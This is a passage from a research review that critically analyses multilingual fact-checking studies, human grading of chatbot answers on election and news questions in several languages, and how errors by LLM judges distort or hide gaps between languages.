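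It is also unclear which claims Shah counted. The paper describes accuracy as covering only refuted claims, but no whole number out of the 109 refuted German claims gives the German score of 70.53%, and all the scores in the table above fit a total of 190. Under either count, Llama correctly rejected at least 143 of the 181 refuted English claims and at most 34 of the 171 Romanian ones, so its behaviour differs greatly between the two languages. Without supported claims, however, we can't tell whether it interprets Romanian evidence poorly or is just less likely to answer "refuted" in Romanian, whatever the evidence.

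Shah writes that both models are most accurate in English, but Qwen's figures are higher in German. The difference is 10 claims out of 190, which could be due to chance. German also has many more claims for which "refuted" is the wrong answer, which would favor a cautious model if Shah counted all the labels.

### Altered evidence

Shah then damaged the evidence in four ways: deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim, changing details in those sentences, and replacing sentences with unrelated ones. Each version affected either 40% or 70% of the sentences concerned.

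Changing details lowered accuracy the most. Llama's English accuracy fell from 80.0% to 22.1% at the lower level and 16.8% at the higher one. Deleting the most relevant sentences at the lower level reduced it only to 55.8%. Unrelated sentences had little effect in German at that level, lowering Llama's accuracy from 70.5% to 66.8%.

Shah treats the fall after misleading edits as a failure. It is one for someone checking whether a rumour is true, but it may be the correct behaviour for a scorer in a factuality pipeline. If an article refutes a claim and an edit makes it agree with the claim, a scorer that follows its source should stop answering "refuted". GPT-4 did not follow its source when it approved facts about Arabic and Bengali biographies that were missing from the page.

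The models' explanations support this reading. Two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, graded the explanations without checking the claims against outside knowledge. With the heaviest misleading edits, DeepSeek's average grade for Llama's English explanations fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25. Shah suggests that such grading underestimates the damage. But three of the five criteria concern political, cultural and linguistic bias, and a model that faithfully followed an altered article could still deserve a good grade on the other two.

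Llama's results for misleading edits contradict the paper's further conclusion that the gap between high- and low-resource languages widens as the evidence gets worse. Llama's English accuracy fell by 63 points, while its Romanian accuracy could fall by at most 18, so the gap between the two languages must have shrunk from 62 points to 17 or less.

### Translating the claims into English

Translation improved both models' results, but it helped Llama far more.

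| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

This comparison is stronger than the one between languages because the claims and labels stay the same. It still can't show whether Llama understood more in English or answered "refuted" more readily. Shah attributes some of the remaining gap with English to meaning lost in translation, but the original English claims are a different set and may be easier.

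Quelle and Bovet (2023) reported in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* that translating non-English claims into English greatly improved fact-checking by OpenAI's models of the time.

Translating training data can be less useful. Shen and colleagues trained one checker on claims in ten high-resource languages and others on the same claims machine-translated into the test language. On X-Fact, the checker trained on untranslated claims scored higher in all five languages they report, by 6.2 points in Dutch and 8.6 in Arabic. A pipeline might therefore work better if it translates the claims it checks but trains its scorer on original text.

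### Scripts and failed instructions

X-Fact's 25 languages are more useful for studying what makes a language difficult than Shah's four, which are too few to show it. In *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification*, Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B on X-Fact's languages, giving the models evidence. The models did best in languages that use Latin script. With extra training, Qwen reached a macro-F1 of 0.34 in Norwegian and about 0.31 in Polish and Indonesian. No model exceeded 0.13 in Arabic, Georgian, Bengali, Gujarati, Punjabi or Marathi.

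The amount of text available in a language predicted the scores less well. Indonesian, which the researchers class as under-represented, did better than German and Spanish. They suggest that official support matters more, since Qwen's developers list both Indonesian and Polish as supported languages. Norwegian wasn't in the training data, but it is closely related to German and Dutch.

The effect of script is hard to separate from other causes. The researchers point out that the models split text in many non-Latin scripts into more tokens, which could be the real problem. The choice of websites may matter too. After Gupta and Srikumar dropped 54 of their 85 websites, at most 31 remained for 25 languages. Most languages therefore depend on a single site, and their scores also reflect which claims its fact-checkers chose to check and how they rate them.

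Some of the errors had nothing to do with judging claims. The models had to answer with an English label, but they sometimes replied in another language or not at all. This table gives the number of invalid replies after extra training:

| Model | Languages in the training data (3,826 claims) | New languages (3,381 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 224 | 225 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 767 | 681 |

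The failures cluster in a few languages. Mistral Nemo replied in Bengali to 325 Bengali claims, and Llama gave empty replies to 111. In a pipeline, such replies can change a score unnoticed. Min's FActScore code, for example, would count all of these claims as supported.

A companion paper, *When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, 2025), compared the same three models with XLM-R, a much smaller multilingual model. After training on X-Fact, XLM-R scored 57.7% on familiar languages and websites, while the best of the larger models scored 16.9%. The comparison favors XLM-R somewhat, because the researchers trained all of its parameters but left most of each larger model unchanged. Even so, XLM-R reached 51.4% when they trained only its final layer.

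They also conclude that the larger models often fail to benefit from evidence, but their figures for Qwen are more ambiguous. Adding evidence lowered its macro-F1 from 16.9% to 15.9% but raised the share of correct verdicts from 29.6% to 39.5%. The evidence may have helped, or Qwen may just have predicted the most common labels more often.

### Judging claims from memory

In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) tested five models without giving them any evidence. They added newer claims, many of them in English, to X-Fact, for a total of 61,514 claims in 30 languages. The models answered "true", "false" or "no verdict". The researchers counted partly true and misleading claims as false.

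| Model | No verdict | Accuracy when it answered | Correct verdicts as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 40.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 33.8% |

The last column is accuracy multiplied by the share of claims each model judged. GPT-4o has the best accuracy but gives fewer correct verdicts than GPT-3.5 or the small Llama because it declines to judge more claims. Declining is often reasonable when there is no evidence. One claim, which fact-checkers had found true, was that Serbia's agricultural exports in early 2011 were 40% higher than a year before. GPT-4o gave no verdict, and GPT-3.5 answered "false".

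Saju and colleagues use 50% as the chance level, which is probably too low. They count both "false" and "partly true" claims as false, and these two labels alone make up 62% of the claims in X-Fact's training data. A model that always answered "false" might well beat Mixtral and the larger Llama.

GPT-3.5's error rate was 49.9% in Serbian, 46% in Arabic and 41.9% in Polish, but only 12.5% in Dutch and 17.1% in German. These figures don't account for differences in what each country's fact-checkers choose to check. In a second analysis, which considered the claim's age, type, original label and other features together, Arabic, Italian and Polish claims were still harder than English ones. This is better evidence that language affects accuracy. The error rate was also higher for claims about the economy and environment (37.1%) than for claims about health (21.9%).

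The finding in the paper's title is less well supported. GPT-3.5 made errors on 41.2% of claims stated as facts and 21.3% of those expressed as opinions, and the other four models also did worse on facts. But GPT-3.5 also sorted the claims into the two groups, and it labeled as an opinion the claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and therefore came from a laboratory. That is a factual claim that is false and easy to reject. The researchers agreed with GPT-3.5's sorting in 48 of the 50 they checked, so they may have meant something broader by "opinion" than most readers would.

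The models often seem to have judged claims by how they sounded. GPT-3.5 correctly judged 79.8% of the claims published after its training data ended and 66.1% of the earlier ones. It should have known less about the later claims, unless they concerned older events or OpenAI had updated the model. A larger share of false claims in the later data could also explain the result.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on nine datasets, including 1,131 claims from X-Fact. It used AUROC, as Ahmad and colleagues did, so habitually answering "false" does not raise a method's score. Scores here are out of 100, and guessing gives 50. The paper's own method, INTRA, combines signals from the internal activity of a model's middle layers into one score.

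| Method | X-Fact | Real-world claims in English | Simple claims about cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked for a verdict | 51.9 | 62.9 | 98.6 |
| INTRA with Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 66.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4.1, without search | 62.8 | 76.7 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Google snippets | 73.3 | 74.4 | 98.4 |

When asked directly, Llama did barely better than guessing on X-Fact, even though it was almost perfect on statements about which country a city is in. Direct questions also led to refusals or similar replies for up to 58% of non-English inputs. INTRA did slightly better, and GPT-4.1 did better than INTRA.

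Search helped most. With five Google snippets per claim, Llama scored almost as well on X-Fact as on the English claims, and it beat GPT-4.1 running without search. The two other small models in the study also scored 73 on X-Fact with search. Some of this improvement may come from the fact-checks themselves, which a search for a published claim can return. Quelle and Bovet removed fact-checking websites from their search results to prevent this, but Vazhentsev and colleagues don't mention doing so.

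Only five languages had enough claims for a separate analysis, and no single method was best in all of them. The highest score was 71 in Romanian, 69 in Tamil, 67 in Indonesian, 64 in Georgian and 59 in Portuguese. Portuguese has by far the most claims in X-Fact's training data, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to explain why it scored lowest. Choosing the best method for each language also makes these scores look better than any one method would achieve in practice.

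### What this means for scorers

Shah's 62-point gap can't be converted into a difference in FActScore, because FActScore counts "refuted" and "not enough evidence" the same way. Llama's mistakes on the Romanian claims would raise the Romanian score if it mostly answered "supported", but wouldn't change the score if it mostly answered "not enough evidence". Shah doesn't report which answers Llama gave instead of "refuted". The study also included no supported claims, so it can't show how often Llama rejects true ones.

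Anyone choosing a scorer therefore needs a test with both supported and unsupported claims in every language, preferably the same claims in the same proportions. They also need to count invalid replies and refusals separately.

Current frontier models may not share the weaknesses of small models. Nearly all the results above come from models released in 2024 or earlier, many with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the most recent large model tested is GPT-4.1. Ahmad and colleagues found that on parallel true and false statements, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored only 0.014 higher in English than in the other languages, a small fraction of the gap for the 3-billion version. In Arabic, the larger model scored 0.851, while the smaller one was close to guessing.

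Those statements are much simpler than a politician's claim about exports, so results on them don't prove that larger models close the gap on published claims. Larger models also don't always do better. Saju's larger Llama was less accurate than the smaller one, and Mistral Nemo gave far more invalid replies than the smaller Qwen. Running Shah's claims through a current model, with supported claims added in each language, would be an easy way to find out how much of the gap remains.

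## People grading deployed chatbots in several languages

Most of the studies above tested models without web search and used other models to score the answers. The chatbots people use often search the web before answering. If people grade those answers, an automated scorer can't distort the comparison between languages, and the results include the effects of search, good or bad. But human grading is slow, so samples are small, and graders may be stricter in one language than in another.

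Here the subject model does the searching, whereas Vu and colleagues used web search to help the scorer. The model decides whether to search, writes a query, receives a list of pages and composes an answer from some of them. Any of these steps can go differently in another language. Search also matters a great deal for recent facts. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's news. Accuracy was 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it.

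### Voting questions in English and Spanish

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies extremism and online manipulation. The researchers asked each chatbot 20 questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen questions per state were ordinary, such as whether a voter in Arizona needs an ID. The other five each contained a false or misleading claim, such as that voting machines had switched votes. The researchers chose the states partly because their voting rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide.

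For the ordinary questions, they first wrote reference answers from official websites. A language model flagged possible errors and omissions in each response, and seven analysts then assigned one of four grades:

- accurate, specific and clear
- correct at its core, but unclear or missing something that could cost a voter their ballot
- outdated
- inaccurate for another reason

The table shows the percentage of answers with the top grade. Some of the Spanish figures are calculated from the published drops.

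| Chatbot model | English | Spanish | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 82 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | 60–64 | over 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 | 56 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 50 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 | 23 |
| All six | 71 | 55 | 16 |

The overall drop is 16 percentage points, not "16 percent" as the report's summary states, so good answers were more than a fifth less common in Spanish. That drop is too large to be chance. The smaller drops, such as GPT-5.5's 11 answers out of 150, are less certain because each chatbot answered each question only once.

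An earlier Proof News investigation, *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, tested five older models on the same 25 questions in both languages and also found a gap.

### Most of the gap comes from omissions

In English, 16% of the answers were incomplete or unclear and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. In Spanish, the figures were about 27% and 18%. Incomplete or unclear answers therefore account for almost two-thirds of the gap between the two languages. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so shorter answers don't explain the difference in completeness.

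FActScore would miss most of this gap, because it doesn't penalise omissions. An answer that correctly explains how to vote by mail but leaves out the deadline can score 100%. This may be one reason Spanish scored as well as English in Multi-FAct but is clearly behind here, although the models and the subject also differ.

Human graders with a current reference can also catch errors that an automated check might approve. Arizona voters whose ballot signature doesn't match have five calendar days after the 2026 elections to fix the problem, but every chatbot except Gemini gave the older deadline of five business days. An automated scorer that retrieved an old page would mark that answer correct.

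### Were the Spanish questions the same?

The English and Spanish questions mostly match, but in nine of the 150 ordinary pairs the Spanish version leaves something out. Seven drop part of the question. For example, the Spanish question about voting by mail in Pennsylvania leaves out the part about whether voters have to request a ballot every year. The other two drop the name of the state. Leaving out the state probably did little harm, because the researchers set each chatbot's location to that state.

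The effect of the shorter Spanish questions depends on how the analysts graded the answers. If they expected the Spanish answers to cover everything in the English question, they would have marked some down for omitting things the Spanish question didn't ask for. If they graded only what the Spanish question asked, the shorter version would have been easier. Even in the worst case, with all six chatbots getting the top grade on all nine questions in English and on none in Spanish, the mismatches would account for only 6 of the 16 points.

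The questions on voting by mail had one of the largest gaps, with 77% of answers complete in English and 42% in Spanish. Two of the ten question pairs, Michigan's and Pennsylvania's, were worded differently in the two languages, which could explain at most 20 of those 35 points. So most of the overall gap can't come from the wording, but the gap on this topic is less certain.

Even with equivalent wording, the questions may also be harder to answer in Spanish because they concern American rules, which official websites probably explain more fully in English. de la Fuente and colleagues found that Spanish answers sometimes translated terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices. The study therefore shows how well the chatbots serve Spanish speakers in the United States. Questions about elections in Mexico could give a different result.

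### Did the graders apply the same standard?

The analysts re-graded 300 answers to check their consistency, but the report gives no rate of agreement. They also compared side by side all 300 answers to the 25 questions with the largest differences between English and Spanish grades. This is a good way to find gaps caused by inconsistent grading. It is less likely to catch an analyst who is slightly stricter in Spanish throughout, or a real difference that the original grades missed.

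The analysts also graded with help from a language model that flagged possible problems. If the model missed more problems in Spanish, the analysts might have missed them too, and the true gap would be larger than 16 points. The gap could be smaller if the model raised more false alarms in Spanish. Grading a sample without the flags would show whether they affected the grades.

For the questions with false claims, a language model did all the grading and analysts checked only 5% of its work. The chatbots rejected the claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. The analysts estimated that the model's grades were between 92% and 100% accurate, so grading errors could easily hide or create a difference of a few points. About one in six Spanish answers to these questions contained no links, compared with 3% in English, and Spanish answers directed users to official sources less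 often (69% against 81%).

### News answers graded by 271 journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger human grading study, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated each answer on each criterion as having "no issues", "some issues" or "significant issues".

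They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. That figure covers poor sourcing, missing context and opinions presented as facts, as well as factual errors. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotations, affected 20% of the answers. The difference matters most for Gemini. The accuracy column in the table below excludes quotations and is calculated from the published counts.

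| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini looks by far the worst overall but had the fewest significant problems with factual accuracy. The test may have caused some of its sourcing problems. Every question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users include. Gemini often responded with phrases like "according to NPR" without linking to any NPR page, and the EBU suspects that the request prompted this.

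### Why the news study can't rank languages

The EBU's web page for the study states that AI misrepresents news "no matter which language" is tested.

Every group of journalists in the EBU's study found serious problems in the chatbots' answers. This doesn't show that the problems were equally common in every language, and according to the full report, the researchers did not design the study to compare languages.

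Each broadcaster produced one set of grades, except Finland's Yle, which produced two because it graded answers in both Finnish and Swedish. Across the 23 sets, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with significant accuracy problems ranged from 8% to 40%. Each set has only about 120 answers, but if the true rate of significant issues were 45% everywhere, chance alone would put most sets between roughly 36% and 54%. Something besides chance must therefore have differed between the sets.

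Language is only one possible explanation for the differences between broadcasters' results, because each broadcaster also used its own journalists, asked the assistants to use its own reporting, and had its own website for them to search. The organisers gave all the journalists the same written and video instructions, with examples of minor and significant issues. Project teams then checked every significant issue the journalists reported. This should have removed unjustified complaints, but it wouldn't have found errors that a lenient grader had missed.

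Four broadcasters graded answers in English, three in French and three in German, which could help separate differences between graders from differences between languages. If the four English sets differed from one another as much as English differed from Georgian, the variation would be weak evidence of a difference between languages. The report gives only the highest and lowest rates, without naming the broadcasters, so readers can't make this comparison. A better design would also have bilingual journalists from different broadcasters grade some of the same answers.

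Answers in English were significantly more likely to include direct links to sources, a difference that a program can detect without graders' judgment by looking for web addresses. The Georgian broadcaster GPB also noted that most answers relied on English-language summaries even when its journalists had asked for its own reporting.

The report's example of "different facts for different users" is weaker evidence because it compares different assistants, each instructed to use a different broadcaster's reporting. ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada named Canada and Mexico as the main targets of Donald Trump's trade war, while Perplexity's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT named the European Union.

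### When the search finds the wrong language

The study of same-day news shows more clearly how search can fail. Suzgun and colleagues tested six models on 2,100 questions based on BBC reporting in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and used a program to score the answers. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages, and every model did worst in Hindi.

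For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. One BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English sources gave 10% to 12%. The models gave the English figure, and the program marked it wrong. An answer like this disagrees with the article but isn't necessarily false, so the Hindi score partly measures whether a model found the same account as the BBC. The Hindi questions also covered more local news, which explains only part of the gap.

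French was within about two points of English in this test, whereas Spanish was 16 points behind in the election study. The two results are compatible because multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model would leave out a deadline, and the French questions came from articles originally written in French. The models also scored 16 to 17 points lower when they answered without options, so the multiple-choice scores overstate accuracy in ordinary use.

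The chatbots in the election study may have done worse partly because they sometimes didn't search at all. When they cited no sources, only a third of their answers to ordinary questions were complete, and fewer than one in ten were in Spanish. They cited similar kinds of sources in both languages, mostly government sites, so a preference for worse sources in Spanish doesn't seem to explain the gap between the languages.

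### How close the tests come to the real product

The election study was meant to imitate ordinary use, but the researchers tested five of the six models through developer interfaces with web search turned on. Only Meta's answers came from the chatbot itself. Developer interfaces may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards that companies add to their consumer products.

The moderation added to deployed chatbots can differ by language. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reports that Copilot's moderation intervened on 93% of English prompts about EU elections but only 23% of Greek ones. A test that bypasses moderation could miss a large difference in what users see.

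The EBU study tested the consumer products, but those change quickly. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the test and on a version of GPT-5 by the time the report came out in October 2025. The election answers date from June 2026, five months before the vote, and companies often update their handling of election questions as a vote approaches.

In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round of testing to 37% in the second, which suggests that the chatbots improved. Some of the drop may come from easier questions, because the organisers of the second round had to choose questions further in advance and included fewer fast-moving stories. The BBC graded only English answers, so the comparison can't show whether other languages improved as much.

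## How scoring errors create or hide a gap between languages

A scorer can reject a true fact or approve a false one. If it makes either mistake more often in one language than in another, the scores can show a gap that doesn't exist or hide one that does. A short formula gives the size of the distortion.

### From the true share to the measured score

Let θ be the true share of correct facts in a model's answers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true facts that the scorer approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of false facts that it approves. Then:

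measured score = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR

Vu and colleagues didn't publish these two rates, but their results are enough to calculate them. Of every 1,000 facts that GPT-4 wrote in Spanish, native speakers with access to the whole internet would find 973 true and 27 false. Gemini, using eight Wikipedia passages as evidence, would mark 728 as true, and its verdicts would match the native speakers' on 740. Both totals are possible only if the 728 include about 720 true facts and 8 false ones. Gemini's TPR is therefore 74% and its FPR 28%.

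The same calculation for the other biographies gives these percentages:

| Biographies by | Language | True share | TPR | FPR | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Spanish | 97.3 | 74.0 | 28 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4 | Arabic | 90.5 | 78.7 | 26 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4 | Bengali | 97.5 | 54.2 | 8 | 53.0 |
| Gemini | Spanish | 82.9 | 72.7 | 18 | 63.3 |
| Gemini | Arabic | 69.2 | 74.8 | 15 | 56.4 |
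| Gemini | Bengali | 82.0 | 52.7 | 3 | 43.8 |

For GPT-4's facts, the formula gives:

Spanish: 0.973 × 0.740 + 0.027 × 0.28 = 0.728

Bengali: 0.975 × 0.542 + 0.025 × 0.08 = 0.530

The true shares are almost equal, but the measured scores are 20 points apart. The scorer recognised 74% of the true facts in Spanish and only 54% in Bengali, and this difference in TPR accounts for nearly all of the gap. Gemini's own biographies show the same pattern, with a true gap of 0.9 points and a measured gap of 19.5.

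These rates measure the whole check, including the source and the retriever. A true fact that is missing from the Bengali page lowers the TPR even if Gemini reads the page perfectly. The FPRs for GPT-4's facts are rough estimates because its biographies probably contained only a few dozen false facts per language.

The scorer made the opposite error with Arabic. GPT-4's Arabic facts were 6.8 points less accurate than its Spanish ones, but the scorer rated the Arabic facts as slightly more accurate. The same scorer can therefore create a false gap for one language and hide a real gap for another in the same experiment.

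The formula also makes web search, the best of Vu's remedies, look less effective. With Google results, Gemini approved 88% to 89% of the true facts in its own biographies in all three languages, so how often it rejected true facts no longer depended much on language. But it also approved 45% of the false Spanish facts and 19% of the false Bengali ones. That difference accounts for most of the remaining six-point gap between the Spanish and Bengali scores.

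### How a generous scorer hides a gap

Even a scorer with the same error rates in every language distorts the gap, because the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the scorer's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a scorer that approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. It overrates any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any model above that. If a model were 90% accurate in English and 60% in Swahili, its measured accuracy would be 84% and 66%, shrinking the gap from 30 points to 18.

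Equal error rates can shrink a gap, but they can't reverse it as long as the scorer approves true facts more often than false ones. Unequal rates can. Suppose a scorer approves 80% of true facts and 28% of false ones in English, and 88% and 70% in Korean. These are close to the rates at which Llama 3.1 8B accepted true and false statements in Park's test, where it had no evidence to read. If 90% of a model's English facts and 70% of its Korean facts are true, the scorer reports:

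English: 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.28 = 0.748

Korean: 0.70 × 0.88 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.826

The model is 20 points worse in Korean but scores 8 points higher. The two scores would be equal only if the true Korean share fell to 27%. A scorer with evidence should do better, but the example shows why high scores in a low-resource language can be a warning sign.

Yeom and colleagues nearly published results that hid a gap of this kind. They planned to grade answers to a translated multiple-choice exam with M-Prometheus, an open model trained to judge text in many languages. Its balanced accuracy in a pilot was 77.4%, which seemed usable. Human reviewers then checked a sample of answers and marked 37.9% correct, while M-Prometheus marked 66.0% correct. The model had marked nearly all of the right answers and almost half of the wrong ones as correct.

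The researchers replaced the judge's verdicts with a check of whether the chosen option matched the answer key. Models scored 19.8 points lower on Hindi questions than on English ones under this method, whereas the judge's verdicts would have shown a gap of 3.8 points. If the judge had made errors at the same rate in both languages, the gap would have been about 10 points, so the judge was probably more lenient with answers to Hindi questions. The 19.8-point gap is also an imperfect measure of ability, because reviewers found major translation defects in 38 of the 144 exam items they audited.

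On another of their tests, with short written answers about local topics, the same judge was too strict. It marked as many answers correct as the reviewers did when the requested language was English, but 14 points fewer when it was Hindi. With only about 50 answers per language, the 14-point difference is uncertain. Still, the judge's results on one test did not predict the direction of its errors on the other.

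### Correcting a score

Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

θ = (measured score − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language models that grade answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the estimator works only if the scorer does better than guessing, meaning that its TPR exceeds its FPR.

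For GPT-4's Bengali facts, the correction gives (0.530 − 0.08) ÷ (0.542 − 0.08) = 0.974, which matches the native speakers' 97.5% apart from rounding. This match doesn't test the method, because the two rates came from the same facts. A fairer test uses the rates from Gemini's biographies to correct the scores of GPT-4's biographies in the same language.

| Language | Measured score | Corrected score | Native speakers, whole internet |
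|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.8 | 100.2 | 97.3 |
| Arabic | 73.7 | 98.2 | 90.5 |
| Bengali | 53.0 | 100.6 | 97.5 |

The correction removes the false gap between Spanish and Bengali and brings all three scores much closer to their true values. But two of the corrected scores exceed 100%, which is impossible, and the Arabic deficit appears as 2 points when it is really 7. Gemini marked a somewhat larger share of both true and false Arabic facts as correct in GPT-4's biographies than in its own, and the borrowed rates don't reflect this difference.

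Lee and colleagues prefer this estimator because it allows the true share to differ between the labelled and tested answers. The correction in mFAVA uses precision, which depends on how common errors are. TPR and FPR don't change just because errors become more or less common, although they can change if the errors become harder to spot.

### Why rates from another language don't work

A measured score gives one equation with three unknowns, so the scorer's error rates can't be calculated from it. Error rates measured in one language, such as English or Spanish, can give the wrong correction in another. With the Spanish rates, for example, GPT-4's corrected Bengali score would be about 54%. The gap with Spanish would then be 43 points, more than twice the uncorrected gap, although the real gap is close to zero.

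Dividing by TPR − FPR causes this amplification. If a scorer approves 60% of true facts and 40% of false ones, the difference is 0.2, so the correction multiplies any error in the numerator by five.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure in a comparison of two models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a TPR − FPR of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

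| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing error rates across languages gave a confident answer in the wrong direction, which was worse than making no correction. Using separate rates avoided that error, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the average of the human labels and adds an adjustment based on the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled answers, giving those verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. Here it got the direction right but overstated the lead.

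Fiedler compared models, but the same arithmetic applies to a judge that grades Spanish better than Bengali. In a less extreme case from the study, on math questions, the judge's quality did not differ clearly between the two models, and the true difference was only 0.3 points. Applying shared rates to both models still produced an 8.9-point lead for Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero.

Researchers have applied error rates measured on one group to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers. On labelled pairs built around AI reviews, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper assumes that these rates also hold for pairs of human comments, and calls this assumption plausible but untested. A study that applies English error rates to Bengali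 makes the same kind of assumption, and Vu's data show that the assumption can be badly wrong.

### Agreement between judges is not a substitute

A judge that gave the same verdict on the same answer in every language would need less validation in each one. Fu and Liu (2025) tested for this consistency in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using five models, five kinds of task and 25 languages. They gave the models matching answers in several languages and measured agreement between the verdicts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The average was about 0.3, and the highest value was 0.54, for GPT-4o on summaries.

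A judge can have a kappa of 0.3 or lower even when its verdicts in two languages usually agree. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of answers to reading-comprehension questions, so its verdicts in two languages would agree on about 95% of answers by chance. The actual agreement works out at 96%, but its kappa was only 0.14 because kappa measures agreement beyond chance. Llama 3.3's results on math answers are more worrying. It accepted 64% of them, with a kappa of 0.10, and its verdicts in two languages agreed on only about 59% of the answers.

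Every answer in Fu and Liu's test was a correct reference answer, so the acceptance rates are true positive rates. The test doesn't measure false positive rates, and a judge that accepted every answer in every language would score 100%.

Fu and Liu found that asking GPT-4o for a brief explanation made it more consistent, raising kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on one task. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. A majority vote of three open models was usually much better than the worst of them, but not always better than the best. On reading comprehension, for example, the vote had a kappa of 0.32, while Qwen 2.5 alone had 0.36.

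A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), an unmodified judge's consistency, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.20 to 0.55 across six datasets. The judge was most consistent on a translated exam, where it was right only 56% of the time. It was most accurate (74%) on a story-completion test, where its kappa was 0.24.

Comparing several judges helps reveal some scoring errors. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six models score the same software projects in eight languages on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4o's scores were 36 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English and 11 points lower in Spanish. In 7 of the 15 pairs of judges, the judge that gave higher scores in one language gave lower scores in another. A study that used only one of these judges could therefore have reported a very different gap between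 languages if it had used another.

Mahmood and colleagues propose a correction that needs no human labels. It predicts each judge's average score in each language from the judge's general strictness and the language's overall average, then subtracts any difference between the actual and predicted averages from the judge's scores in that language. On a separate set of answer pairs in seven languages, the correction raised the judges' agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%.

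The method is useful for comparing judges, but it leaves each language's average over all the judges unchanged. If every judge scored Swahili five points too low, the corrected average would still be five points too low. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that only an outside standard, such as human labels, can remove an error that all the judges share. Such errors are likely in languages for which all the models had little training text.

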